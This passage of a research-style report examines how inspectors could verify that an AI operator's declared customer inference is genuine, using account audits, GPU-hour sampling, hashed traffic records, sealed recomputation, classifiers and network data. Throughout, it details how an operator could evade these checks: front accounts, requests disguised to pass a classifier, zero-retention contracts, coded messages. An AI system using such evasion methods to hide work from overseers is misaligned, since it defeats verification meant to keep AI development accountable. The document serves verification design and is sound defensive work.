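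An inspector could run similar tests on an operator's invoices, but they would probably work less well. Cryptocurrency buyers choose how much to buy, but a usage-based AI bill depends on how many tokens the customer used, so there is less reason to expect round numbers. An operator that knew about the tests could also copy the pattern of real customers' bills. The tests could still help an inspector decide which customers to investigate first.

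### Real users who leave little or no payment trail

Even honest revenue figures depend on what a company counts. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $70 billion. In October, the company told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the difference came from sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

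Both methods comply with US accounting rules, but an inspector who compared two operators by revenue would see a 40 percent difference even if their customers were the same. The agreement would have to specify a common measure. The most useful one would be the amount end customers paid, whether to the operator or to a partner, and the inspector would need the partners' records to calculate it. McEachran reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers, so without those records an inspector could trace only about half of the company's sales to the people who paid.

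Payment records don't cover use paid for with free credits, which operators and cloud companies give to start-ups and researchers. These recipients may be genuine customers, but there is no bank record of them paying. A front customer could also run entirely on credits, without sending any money. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of credits along with the list of payments, and treat large grants of credits as spending by the operator.

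Contracts can also separate payment from use. Kahn writes that Anthropic has been moving business customers toward multi-year contracts with minimum spending, in exchange for cheaper tokens. A customer with such a contract may pay for tokens it never uses, and one that pays in advance may use them long after paying. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid for what they used, which keeps payment and use fairly close together. Most of the rest came from subscriptions. A subscriber to Anthropic's basic plan pays $20 a month whether they make ten requests or a thousand. When a company includes an AI assistant in a larger software package, the invoice may not list a separate price for it.

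A real payment can also come from someone who is lying about who they are. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate doesn't separate false identities from other violations, but it does mean that an operator can earn a lot of real income from customers it should not have believed about who they were or what they were doing.

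Free users leave no payment records. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and anyone can use its basic version without paying. An operator with a popular free service could truthfully declare a lot of external inference that bank records couldn't confirm. It could also disguise its hidden research as free usage, which would avoid the fees, tax and false invoices involved in faking paying customers. The inspector would then have only the user accounts to examine.

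## Can an audit of accounts show that their holders are independent?

An account audit checks some of the users on the operator's list against outside evidence. Unlike payment records, it covers free users as well as paying ones. A thorough audit can usually establish that an account holder exists. Independence is harder to establish, because a company's recorded owner may be acting for someone else.

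### From the list to the account holder

The inspector needs a list of every external account and the computing each one used in a given month. An operator could leave its false accounts off the list, so the inspector adds up the computing used by the listed accounts and compares the total with the external inference that the operator declared. If the total is lower, some of the declared traffic doesn't belong to any listed account. The operator also has to hand over the list before anyone knows which accounts the inspector will examine, because otherwise it could move suspicious traffic out of those accounts.

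Software should then search the whole list for accounts that share a payment card, a device or an address. A small sample won't work, because two accounts with the same card would almost never both appear in it. Shared details don't prove much on their own, because families share cards and thousands of students may share one university's internet address. But if forty companies in different industries signed up from the same laptop, the inspector should examine every one.

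Next the inspector draws a sample of accounts. Suppose it includes the shipping firm from the earlier example. The operator hands over what it has on the firm, such as the sign-up date, login records and payment details, and the inspector looks for the rest elsewhere. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a company that rents out AI chips might ask of its customers, including proof of incorporation, a registered office, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it adds aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. The provider would check the answers against company registers at home and abroad. An inspector would also compare the names with lists of the operator's employees, suppliers and investors.

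Finding the beneficial owners can be the hardest step. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. If five people own 20 percent each, none of them meets the ownership test, so the inspector has to work out who controls the company. The registered owner may also be a nominee, someone who lends their name to the real owner. Many registers record what the company told them without checking it. Egan and Heim expected a US reporting requirement to make ownership information easier to get starting in January 2024, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

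Finally, the inspector contacts the firm at an address obtained from an independent source, as a financial auditor would when seeking external confirmation. The most useful questions are about the work. The employee who asked the model to fix the scheduling program should be able to show the program and explain what was wrong with it. A company that exists only to hold an account would find this difficult, although an operator with good engineers could prepare a demonstration.

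Individual users leave less to check. A passport shows that a person exists, but not that they sent the requests. An employee of the operator could open accounts in the names of willing relatives, using genuine documents. The inspector would have to ask the relatives what they used the model for, and they could say they don't remember.

### How many accounts to examine

An inspector can't do all this for millions of accounts but doesn't need to. Suppose a fraction *f* of the items on a list is false. A random draw misses the false items with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of drawing at least one false item is therefore:

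1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of the items are false, 59 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That chance doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 59 draws work as well for ten million items as for ten thousand.

The number of draws needed, however, depends heavily on what counts as an item. Suppose ten of an operator's ten million accounts are false but use 5 percent of the computing. If the inspector picks accounts at random, each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a false one. The chance that 59 draws include any of the ten is about 1 in 17,000, and the inspector would need about three million draws for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

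The inspector can solve this by sampling GPU-hours instead of accounts. He numbers all the GPU-hours in the log, picks 59 at random and examines the account behind each. One GPU often serves several accounts in the same batch, so the log has to divide its time among them, for example by tokens. Each draw now has a 5 percent chance of landing on one of the ten false accounts, so 59 draws are enough again. Financial auditors use a similar method called monetary unit sampling, in which every dollar has the same chance of selection. A million-dollar invoice is therefore a thousand times more likely to come up than a thousand-dollar one.

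Weighting the draws by computing also means the operator can't avoid the sample by splitting the work among more accounts. False accounts that use 5 percent of the computing get 5 percent of the draws, whether there are ten of them or a hundred thousand. But splitting makes each account harder to examine, because a small personal account leaves much less evidence than the account of a company that spends millions of dollars.

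The operator supplies the weights, so it could understate how much computing its false accounts used. It would then have to add the missing hours to other accounts to keep the total the same. If it added them to the shipping firm's account, the firm's bills would not match the log. Adding them to free users' accounts would be safer, since free users have no bills and probably don't know how much they used.

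The calculation so far assumes that the inspector recognizes every false account. If half the false accounts in the sample pass the examination, each draw has only a 2.5 percent chance of exposing one, and the inspector needs 119 draws. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one false account.

| False share of the computing | All false accounts fail the examination | Half pass | Nine in ten pass |
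|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The first row fits the earlier example of a company that has slowed down and disguised a tenth of its customer traffic. Even if nine in ten of its false accounts could pass, an inspector would need only about 300 examinations. An inspector who makes only 59 draws a month still makes 708 in a year, which gives a 97 percent chance of drawing an account from a false group that uses half a percent of the computing.

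The audit's weak point is that nobody knows how often a false account would pass the examination. The operator can study the examination and move its hidden work into the false accounts most likely to pass. If all of them pass, the inspector won't expose any, however many accounts it samples. The inspector could roughly estimate the pass rate by having a separate team set up false companies and counting how many the examiners catch. That team would need about as much money and patience as a cheating operator, or the test would overstate how well the examination works.

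If computing use is proportional to revenue, Sacra's figures for Anthropic suggest that about 44 of 59 draws would fall on customers that spend at least $100,000 a year. Most of these customers should have offices, staff and company records. The other 15 draws would fall among the roughly 40 million smaller customers, and free users would add more small accounts. An operator that understood the method would probably hide its work in these small accounts.

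### One user posing as many

Computer scientists have studied whether users can prove that they are separate people without showing documents. They studied this in peer-to-peer networks, where computers belonging to different people share work without a central server. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that, except under very unrealistic conditions, one participant can always pose as several unless a trusted authority vouches for participants' identities.

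In Douceur's proof, participants know each other only through messages, so two of them can show directly that they are different only by doing something that one could not do alone. For example, each might have to solve, within a time limit, a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can solve a thousand puzzles and claim a thousand identities. An AI operator has far more computing power than almost any of its customers, so it could pose as a vast number of them.

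Everyone also has to take the test at once. If they take turns, an attacker can use the same machine to solve puzzles under one name after another. An operator can't ask tens of millions of customers to respond at the same moment.

Letting participants vouch for each other doesn't show that they are independent either. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to approve any number of others. Even an attacker with no more computing power than an ordinary participant can gain extra identities by passing the tests of different groups of honest participants at different times. The system is safe only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur concluded that a large network can't meet these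 conditions.

The result doesn't rule out an account audit, because an inspector isn't limited to messages. Douceur's model deliberately leaves out direct physical connections, which would themselves identify a participant, but an inspector can visit an office or ask to see a passport. Someone still has to act as the trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this authority must make sure each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

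For a domestic auditor, the natural authority on identity is the government that issues passports and registers companies. In a treaty between rivals, that government may be the party under suspicion. Even an honest authority would establish only that account holders are distinct from one another. If the operator paid fifty people to send its prompts, all fifty would pass, even if the audit required credentials proving that each person is unique. Finding out whether account holders work for the operator would take a separate investigation.

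### Filecoin's human reviewers

Filecoin, a storage network, faced almost the same problem. It rewards storage providers with newly created coins of its own cryptocurrency, according to how much storage they contribute. Cryptographic proofs show that a provider is holding the data, but they can't show that anybody wanted it stored, just as recomputation can't show that a customer wanted an answer. A provider could fill its disks with junk, act as its own client and collect the reward.

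The network responded with a program called Filecoin Plus, in which people reviewed clients. A client applied to a reviewer, first called a notary and later an allocator, and explained who it was, what data it had and where it planned to store the data. If the reviewer approved, the client received an allowance called DataCap. Storage that used DataCap counted ten times as much toward the provider's rewards as ordinary storage.

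This gave providers a strong reason to obtain DataCap by any means. Community members accused some clients of acting for the providers that stored their data, and some reviewers of approving clients too easily. They also argued over whether the network should reward providers for storing another copy of a public dataset, or data that nobody could retrieve. The program added automated reports to detect duplicate data and clients that relied on too few providers. Some participants wanted to abolish the tenfold bonus, partly because they didn't want a small group of reviewers deciding which uses were real.

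Filecoin's reviewers could examine applications and storage records in public, but inspectors of AI accounts would usually have to work in private. Outsiders would therefore have fewer chances to notice a careless or corrupt decision. An AI agreement might also create a similar incentive. If every GPU-hour of external inference exempted an operator from a limit, the operator would benefit from getting customers approved, so it should have no part in choosing or paying the reviewer.

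### Know-your-customer rules for computing

Governments have mostly considered having the companies that sell computing check their customers, as banks already do under know-your-customer rules. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the United States extend such rules to companies that rent out enough AI chips to train a frontier model. They suggested a threshold of about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, so that only a handful of projects would qualify at first. They set aside inference, which has far more customers.

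Egan and Heim's account of banking suggests what could go wrong. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then split their transactions to stay below $10,000 a day, the level above which banks had to report them. Egan and Heim warn that AI developers could similarly split a large project to stay below a computing threshold. They expect providers to detect a single customer posing as several.

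*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a later comment to the US Commerce Department, suggested using private set intersection to find customers that divide their work among several providers. This cryptographic method lets two companies learn which names appear on both their lists without revealing the others. An inspector could use it to look for customers that also have accounts with an unrelated AI company. The operator is somewhat less likely to have invented such customers, though a front customer could open a second account cheaply.

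In January 2024, the Commerce Department's export control agency announced a proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (BIS, 2024). The rule would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, according to the National Law Review. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal gave too little guidance on what an adequate program would look like and ignored the limits on what cloud companies can find out about their customers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. That March, the AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

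A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced AI chips if they know that the data center will provide significant computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors. The law firm advises data center operators to reconsider how they investigate their customers.

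This may make it normal to trace the ownership of large customers, which would help an inspector. But the rule concerns the location of the customer's parent company, so a customer secretly owned by a US data center's owner would satisfy it. Know-your-customer rules also depend on the seller being willing to report a suspicious buyer. In an audit of external inference, the seller is under suspicion, so its customer files are only a starting point.

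### What false accounts look like to a provider that wants to find them

AI companies already have a strong commercial reason to detect false accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which wouldn't be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect, but request metadata matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Anthropic also compared its findings with those of other companies that had seen the same activity.

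Banning one account didn't end a campaign, because the resellers that supplied access replaced banned accounts with new ones and spread the traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes people most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

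The US government made broader accusations in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six Chinese developers and dates the activity to at least late 2024. The agencies describe requests that arrived directly, through cloud companies and through services that automatically hid information about the user. They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the advisory describes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, but presents no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government probably knew about the activity. China's embassy called a similar White House accusation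 "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

In some of these accounts, many people were using one identity, which is the opposite of a Sybil attack. The advisory describes developers sharing premium subscriptions that their companies bought in bulk. Research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, summarized in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, found unauthorized resellers splitting subscriptions among dozens of users. Lawfare reports that resellers also register accounts in bulk to collect free sign-up credits. An inspector who sampled a shared subscription and confirmed who opened it would still not know who had used most of the computing.

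An operator hiding its own research would have some advantages over these developers. It would know which patterns its detection system looks for, could give each false account a separate card, device and schedule, and could edit the login records before handing them over. The developers had to work cheaply and in a hurry, against a company that was trying to stop them, and they still sent millions of requests before anyone caught them.

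A few false names in a sample would not justify accusing the operator of cheating, because outsiders deceive honest operators too. If the rule-breaking customers behind 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue used a similar share of the computing, 59 draws would include three or four of them on average, though many would have broken rules that have nothing to do with identity.

The inspector would have to find out who was behind each account. It would help to ask other AI companies whether they had seen the same payment cards, addresses or patterns of requests. Outsiders who distill several companies' models, training copies on their outputs, tend to have accounts with more than one of them. A front customer set up to use one operator's spare GPUs has no need to buy from competitors, although a careful operator might pay for some requests elsewhere to make the front look like an ordinary distiller.

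## What can a sample of requests and responses show?

Small accounts are hard to audit, but each of their requests has a prompt and an answer. An inspector could read a random sample of these and might find that some look more like research than customer service. The sample must come from the traffic that actually passed through the machines, and the operator must be able to submit it without exposing customers' conversations. The designs that Cankaya and his colleagues drafted in 2026 go a long way toward meeting both conditions, but they do much less to show who wrote the requests.

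### Commit and challenge

The operator first commits to a hash, or short fingerprint, of every record, and the inspector later picks at random which records the operator must produce. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. If the inspector holds the hash of a request from March, the operator can't produce a rewritten version in June without the inspector noticing.

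*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the device that makes the hashes on the link between the data center and the outside world. Customers' requests arrive encrypted, so the device usually sits just behind the gateway that decrypts them. Before hashing a packet's contents, the device overwrites the parts of the header that could take almost any value, such as port numbers, because the operator could use them to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. The new values come from two number generators, one belonging to each side. Each generator commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither side controls the result.

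The inspector's device sends the hashes over an optical fiber, and a glass splitter sends an identical copy of the signal to the operator. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the device sent nothing else. Both sides record when each hash arrives. In Cankaya's larger system, the device sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information.

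The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which files. In an entry, the operator might claim that the traffic between two given times contains the answer to a particular request. The inspector doesn't have to trust the manifest, since each challenge tests part of it. Without a manifest, the inspector could only pick stretches of traffic long enough to contain some complete requests, because the device cuts up the stream regardless of where requests begin or end. To sample by GPU-hours, as in an account audit, the inspector would also need the manifest to include the account and the number of tokens.

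Keeping the data takes a lot of storage. Services that show an answer as the model writes it may send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, so a 500-token answer could take up about 100 kilobytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* treats one token per wrapper as the worst case.

These commitments prevent an operator from waiting to see which accounts the inspector investigates and then fabricating conversations for them. If the API key is still attached when a request passes the device, the operator also can't move the request to another account later. But the commitments don't show that a request came from an outside user, because an operator that sends itself a request also commits to an authentic record of it. The hashed data also omits connection details, so an inspector of customer traffic would probably want a second record, made in front of the gateway, of the network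 address each request came from.

### Sealed evaluation

Since the records are confidential, the inspector never receives them. The operator enters them into the isolated facility that does the recomputation, where each side has computers it trusts. Cankaya's procedure for a challenge has five steps:

1. The inspector sends in the chosen hashes over a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the details needed for recomputation.
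2. Each side's computers reassemble the request and response and check them against the hashes.
3. Each side's computers run the request again and compare the output with the record.
4. They screen the work for compliance. They check whether it was inference or training, whether the model is on the approved list and whether the use was a forbidden one. AI agents could do some of this screening.
5. The two sides' computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the facility only if they agree.

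If the computers find no problem, the result only needs to contain the hashes that the inspector chose. Otherwise, it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The operator's equipment retransmits the result on its own schedule, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light.

A challenge can also end early, with different consequences depending on what went wrong:

| What happens | What follows |
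|---|---|
| The operator can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash | The operator fails the challenge outright |
| Recomputation gives a different output | An investigation, because the operator may have given false details or run something else, or the equipment may have malfunctioned |
| The two sides' computers disagree | No result leaves, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation |

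The inspector's computers could be programmed to disagree, which would leak one bit of information each time. Cankaya therefore wants the sides to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

The whole system is still a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya hopes to build nearly everything from parts already on sale, for less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Some components already exist. Companies sell equipment that stores network traffic and reassembles files from it, and researchers have converted network switches into devices that rewrite packet headers. Cankaya also cites Verde, a system that gets identical outputs from a language model on several kinds of Nvidia GPU.

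The fourth step matters most for customer traffic and is the hardest to automate, because it involves judging what a request was for.

### What the text can reveal

Suppose a sample includes both requests from the earlier example, in which the shipping firm's employee pastes in a scheduling program and the operator's research agent pastes in a script that prepares training data. If the script contains function names from the operator's private code, that is strong evidence of internal work, because an outsider shouldn't have that code. Other signs are more ambiguous, and an operator could remove any of them.

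| Sign of internal work | Innocent explanation | How the operator could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at one task | A customer is testing its own product | Reword the task each time and spread the attempts over many accounts |
| Instructions to grade answers against a rubric | A school is marking essays | Present the grading as schoolwork |
| The operator's own code or file names | An employee used a personal account for something unrelated, or the code leaked | Have a model rename everything first |
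| Training scripts and experimental results | A university or start-up is doing AI research | Divide the work into general programming questions |

Signs of ordinary use include spelling mistakes, sudden changes of subject, complaints about a bad answer, and references to particular colleagues or orders. A business customer's traffic might also drop at night and on weekends. But a lot of genuine traffic has none of these features. An insurance company's software may send the same instructions a million times, each time with a different claim attached, which looks much like repeated attempts at one task.

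A reader who correctly identified every piece of AI research in the sample still would not know whom it was for, because universities, start-ups and rival developers all use commercial models for such work. For example, the grading requests from DeepSeek's fraudulent accounts could have been mistaken for Anthropic's own.

An operator is also well equipped to write convincing requests, since it has a model that writes fluently and, unless it deletes them, millions of real conversations to imitate. The research agent could disguise its script as one that sorts cargo records and ask for help with the same bug. This would be awkward for a long project that depends on a large body of code, because the agent would have to disguise the code consistently and translate the answers back. Disguising many rollouts would be easy, because their tasks are often ordinary programming problems already. An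 operator could also put coded messages in its requests. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* doesn't try to prevent that, since users can type anything they like.

The operator could also resend old customer requests. Because customers wrote them, no test of style would expose them. The resent requests could be filler, but they could also be research, since a developer can use new attempts at old requests as rollouts. If the operator hashed every request separately, an inspector could compare the hashes to look for repeats, but paraphrasing each request with software would defeat the comparison.

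Reading the text is still useful because it makes research harder to hide. The operator has to disguise every request without knowing which ones the inspector will sample. Cankaya's design also lets the inspector recheck old records with newer software, so a disguise that works in 2027 may fail in 2029. Some offenders won't disguise anything. Dean and Larsen warn of conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about, and a research team that borrows customer capacity may be concentrating on fooling its own managers. A sampled request also lets an account auditor ask more specific questions. For example, the auditor could ask the shipping firm about the scheduling program instead of its use of AI in general.

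### Using an AI classifier to read the sample

Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day even if it samples sparsely. People could not read that many, so the system would rely mostly on a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories and is usually an AI model itself. Dean and Larsen also propose combining AI and human classification to decide which of a company's work advances capabilities.

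Suppose that 2 percent of the traffic declared as external is really the operator's own, and that a classifier makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time for both kinds of traffic. In a sample of 100,000 requests, 2,000 are false and 98,000 are genuine. The classifier correctly flags 1,900 of the false requests and misses 100. It also flags 4,900 genuine requests. The share of flagged requests that are really false is:

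(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

So 72 percent of the flags are false alarms, although the classifier is right 95 percent of the time. Genuine requests outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of the genuine requests produces more flags than correctly flagging 95 percent of the false ones. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| False share of traffic | False requests flagged | Genuine requests flagged | Correct flags per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Flags that are correct |
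|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 2% | 99% | 1% | 1,980 | 980 | 67% |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 400 | 4,900 | 8% |

The last row is the most realistic for an operator that is trying to cheat. A classifier's error rate comes from tests on collected examples, and a cheating operator would write requests that differ from them. It might also be able to practice against the classifier. Cankaya suggests that the computers in the sealed facility could check whether both sides have signed a program before running it. An operator would probably insist on examining a classifier before signing it, and could then revise its requests until they passed. Later screening with new software would reduce this advantage.

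The inspector could estimate the overall share of false traffic instead of judging each request. In the first row of the table, the classifier flags 6.8 percent of the sample, whereas it would flag 5 percent if all the traffic were genuine. Dividing the difference of 1.8 percentage points by the 90-point gap between the flagging rates for false and genuine traffic gives the correct answer of 2 percent. But an honest operator whose customers did slightly more AI research might have a false-alarm rate of 6.8 percent, which would produce the same result with no false traffic. To tell the two operators apart, the inspector would have to measure the false-alarm rate on each operator's own genuine traffic, perhaps by running the classifier on requests from customers that have passed a thorough account audit.

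Combining the results for each account helps more, though less than it would if the errors were random. With random errors, the classifier would flag about two of 40 sampled requests from a genuine account and about 38 of 40 from a false one, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But a genuine start-up that trains its own models would have most of its requests flagged, month after month, and a second classifier would probably make the same mistake. An operator could also add harmless requests to a false account so that a smaller share is flagged, though it would have to use computing power to run them.

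A classifier is therefore better at choosing which accounts to investigate than at proving a violation. Cankaya describes a similar problem with technical faults. If the inspector treats every fault as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but if the operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, it has less reason to fear detection. He wants the sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate. With the figures above, a system screening a million requests a day would produce 49,000 false alarms, so the sides would also have to agree on how many flags justify a closer look at an account.

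To make some of this uncertainty public, Dean and Larsen propose reports that include an estimated error rate and a list of the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, chosen at random, with projects that used more computing more likely to be picked. Doing the same for inference would mean publishing 30 customers' conversations, which would be much harder to justify.

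### When there is no transcript

Zero data retention is a contract term that bars a provider from keeping a customer's requests and responses. It conflicts with commit and challenge, because under Cankaya's rules an operator fails if it can't produce the data behind a hash. An honest operator that kept its promise not to store a hospital's data would therefore look the same as one that had destroyed evidence.

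Dean and Larsen's log would still record everything about the use of a customer with zero data retention except the transcript, and they treat how to classify this computing as a separate problem. The software that monitors requests for misuse also keeps no transcript if its input came from one of these customers. The log doesn't require transcripts of internal inference that falls under zero data retention either.

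This would be an obvious place to hide research. An operator could sign a zero-retention contract with a front customer, and the inspector would have nothing to read. There are a few things an inspector could do about it:

- Report this traffic separately. If it made up 3 percent of external inference, an inspector might tolerate the uncertainty. If it rose to 30 percent soon after the agreement took effect, the inspector should ask why.
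- Examine every large customer that has such a contract, instead of only a sample. There will at least be a signed contract and a named organization to contact.
- Pick the sample immediately. The operator would hold each record for a few minutes, and if the inspector didn't choose it, delete it. The sealed facility would examine the chosen records and then wipe them. Customers would have to accept this brief delay, and the inspector could never go back to the records with better software.
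- Classify each request while the model is answering it, and keep only the resulting label. The inspector would then need some assurance that the operator had used the agreed classifier and recorded its labels honestly.
- Ask the customer, which may have kept its own copy. A hash of the individual request would show whether that copy was authentic, but a front customer could supply authentic copies too.

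Choosing immediately seems the best of these for large accounts, because it provides the same evidence as an ordinary challenge. But it would weaken the contract term, and some customers might refuse. The operator could then count their traffic as unverified, which would give it a reason to limit the number of such contracts.

### Proving which model answered

Recomputation requires a sealed facility because it uses the operator's weights and its customers' text. A cryptographic proof could replace some of the recomputation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve, which uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation or learning its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights.

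The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated the response. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system makes these proofs in batches after the model has answered, and that requests are limited to 1,024 tokens. A research agent's long session would exceed that limit.

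The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 processor can prove about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

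With that much overhead, no company could prove all its traffic. But an operator can make the proofs after serving the requests, so it could prove only those that an inspector chooses. If the inspector chose one request in 10,000, an overhead of 72 times would add about 0.7 percent to the computing used for serving. Checking 300 proofs one after another would take under an hour and a half. Cankaya treats such proofs as his second option, which would replace the sealed facility if they become practical.

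The developers also used the proof assistant Lean to show that a false claim would not pass the protocol's check. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the program that actually runs might not match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Proofs could eventually help with zero data retention. The agreed classifier could be a model, so in principle an operator could prove that the classifier gave a request a certain label and then delete the request. The proof would have to hide the request's text from the inspector and tie that text to the hash recorded on the network link.

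FlashProve does not prove who sent a request. Razzaq lists four uses that Anthropic suggests, including letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference, in support of pacing rules. That would help an inspector rule out a training run, but the operator's proof would be equally valid whether the request came from the shipping firm or from the operator's own research agent.

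## What can internet companies' data say about where requests come from?

Many requests pass through other companies before reaching the operator, and those companies keep their own records. For an AI service, checking these records is the nearest equivalent to counting Luckin Coffee's customers at the door. The records can show that an operator claims far more users than it has. They are weaker evidence about any particular request, because they identify the last machine that forwarded it, which may not belong to whoever wanted the answer.

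### The route of a request

Suppose the shipping firm's employee opens the operator's website to ask about the scheduling program. The employee's computer first gets the website's numerical (IP) address from a domain-name resolver, a kind of directory. The firm's internet provider then carries the encrypted request in packets labeled with the sender's and recipient's addresses. The packets may pass through an exchange point, a facility where networks hand traffic to one another. Many websites also use a content delivery network, a company whose servers receive visitors' requests, decrypt them, block attacks and forward the rest.

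App stores and audience panels have some data on use, even though requests don't pass through them. An audience panel is a group of volunteers who let a research firm record which sites and apps they use.

| Holder | What it records | What encryption hides from it | Share of use it covers | Published figures on AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content delivery network | Sender's address, time and size of each request | Nothing, if it decrypts the traffic | All requests to the sites it serves, none to operators with their own network | Traffic from AI crawlers |
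| Internet provider | Addresses, times and volumes | Text, account and exact number of tokens | Its own subscribers | Few |
| Exchange point | Volumes between networks, sometimes samples of packets | The same | Only what crosses it; large networks often connect directly | Total traffic, rarely by service |
| Domain-name resolver | Which names each address looked up | Nothing about the lookup, but it never receives the request | People who use that resolver | Daily popularity rankings |
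| App store | Downloads, updates and some subscriptions | It never receives the request | Apps only | Download rankings |
| Audience panel | Volunteers' visits | Nothing, if its software runs on their devices | A small sample, mostly consumers | Estimates of visits and users |
| Gateway to many models | Account, model, time and tokens | Nothing, because it decrypts requests to forward them | Its own customers | Studies of usage |

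Cloudflare runs both a content delivery network and a public DNS resolver, so it has one of the widest views of internet traffic. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) reports that the company handles an average of more than 81 million web requests and about 67 million domain-name queries per second. Since February 2025, Cloudflare (2025) has published daily rankings of generative AI services based on anonymized queries to its resolver.

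A ranking gives the order of the services but not how much people use them, so an operator could overstate its traffic by a tenth without contradicting the ranking. Computers also store an address for a while after looking it up, so one lookup may precede one request or thousands. Simon Willison, a software developer, suspects that the rankings undercount Google's Gemini because people also use it on google.com, and a lookup of that site doesn't show whether they wanted the AI.

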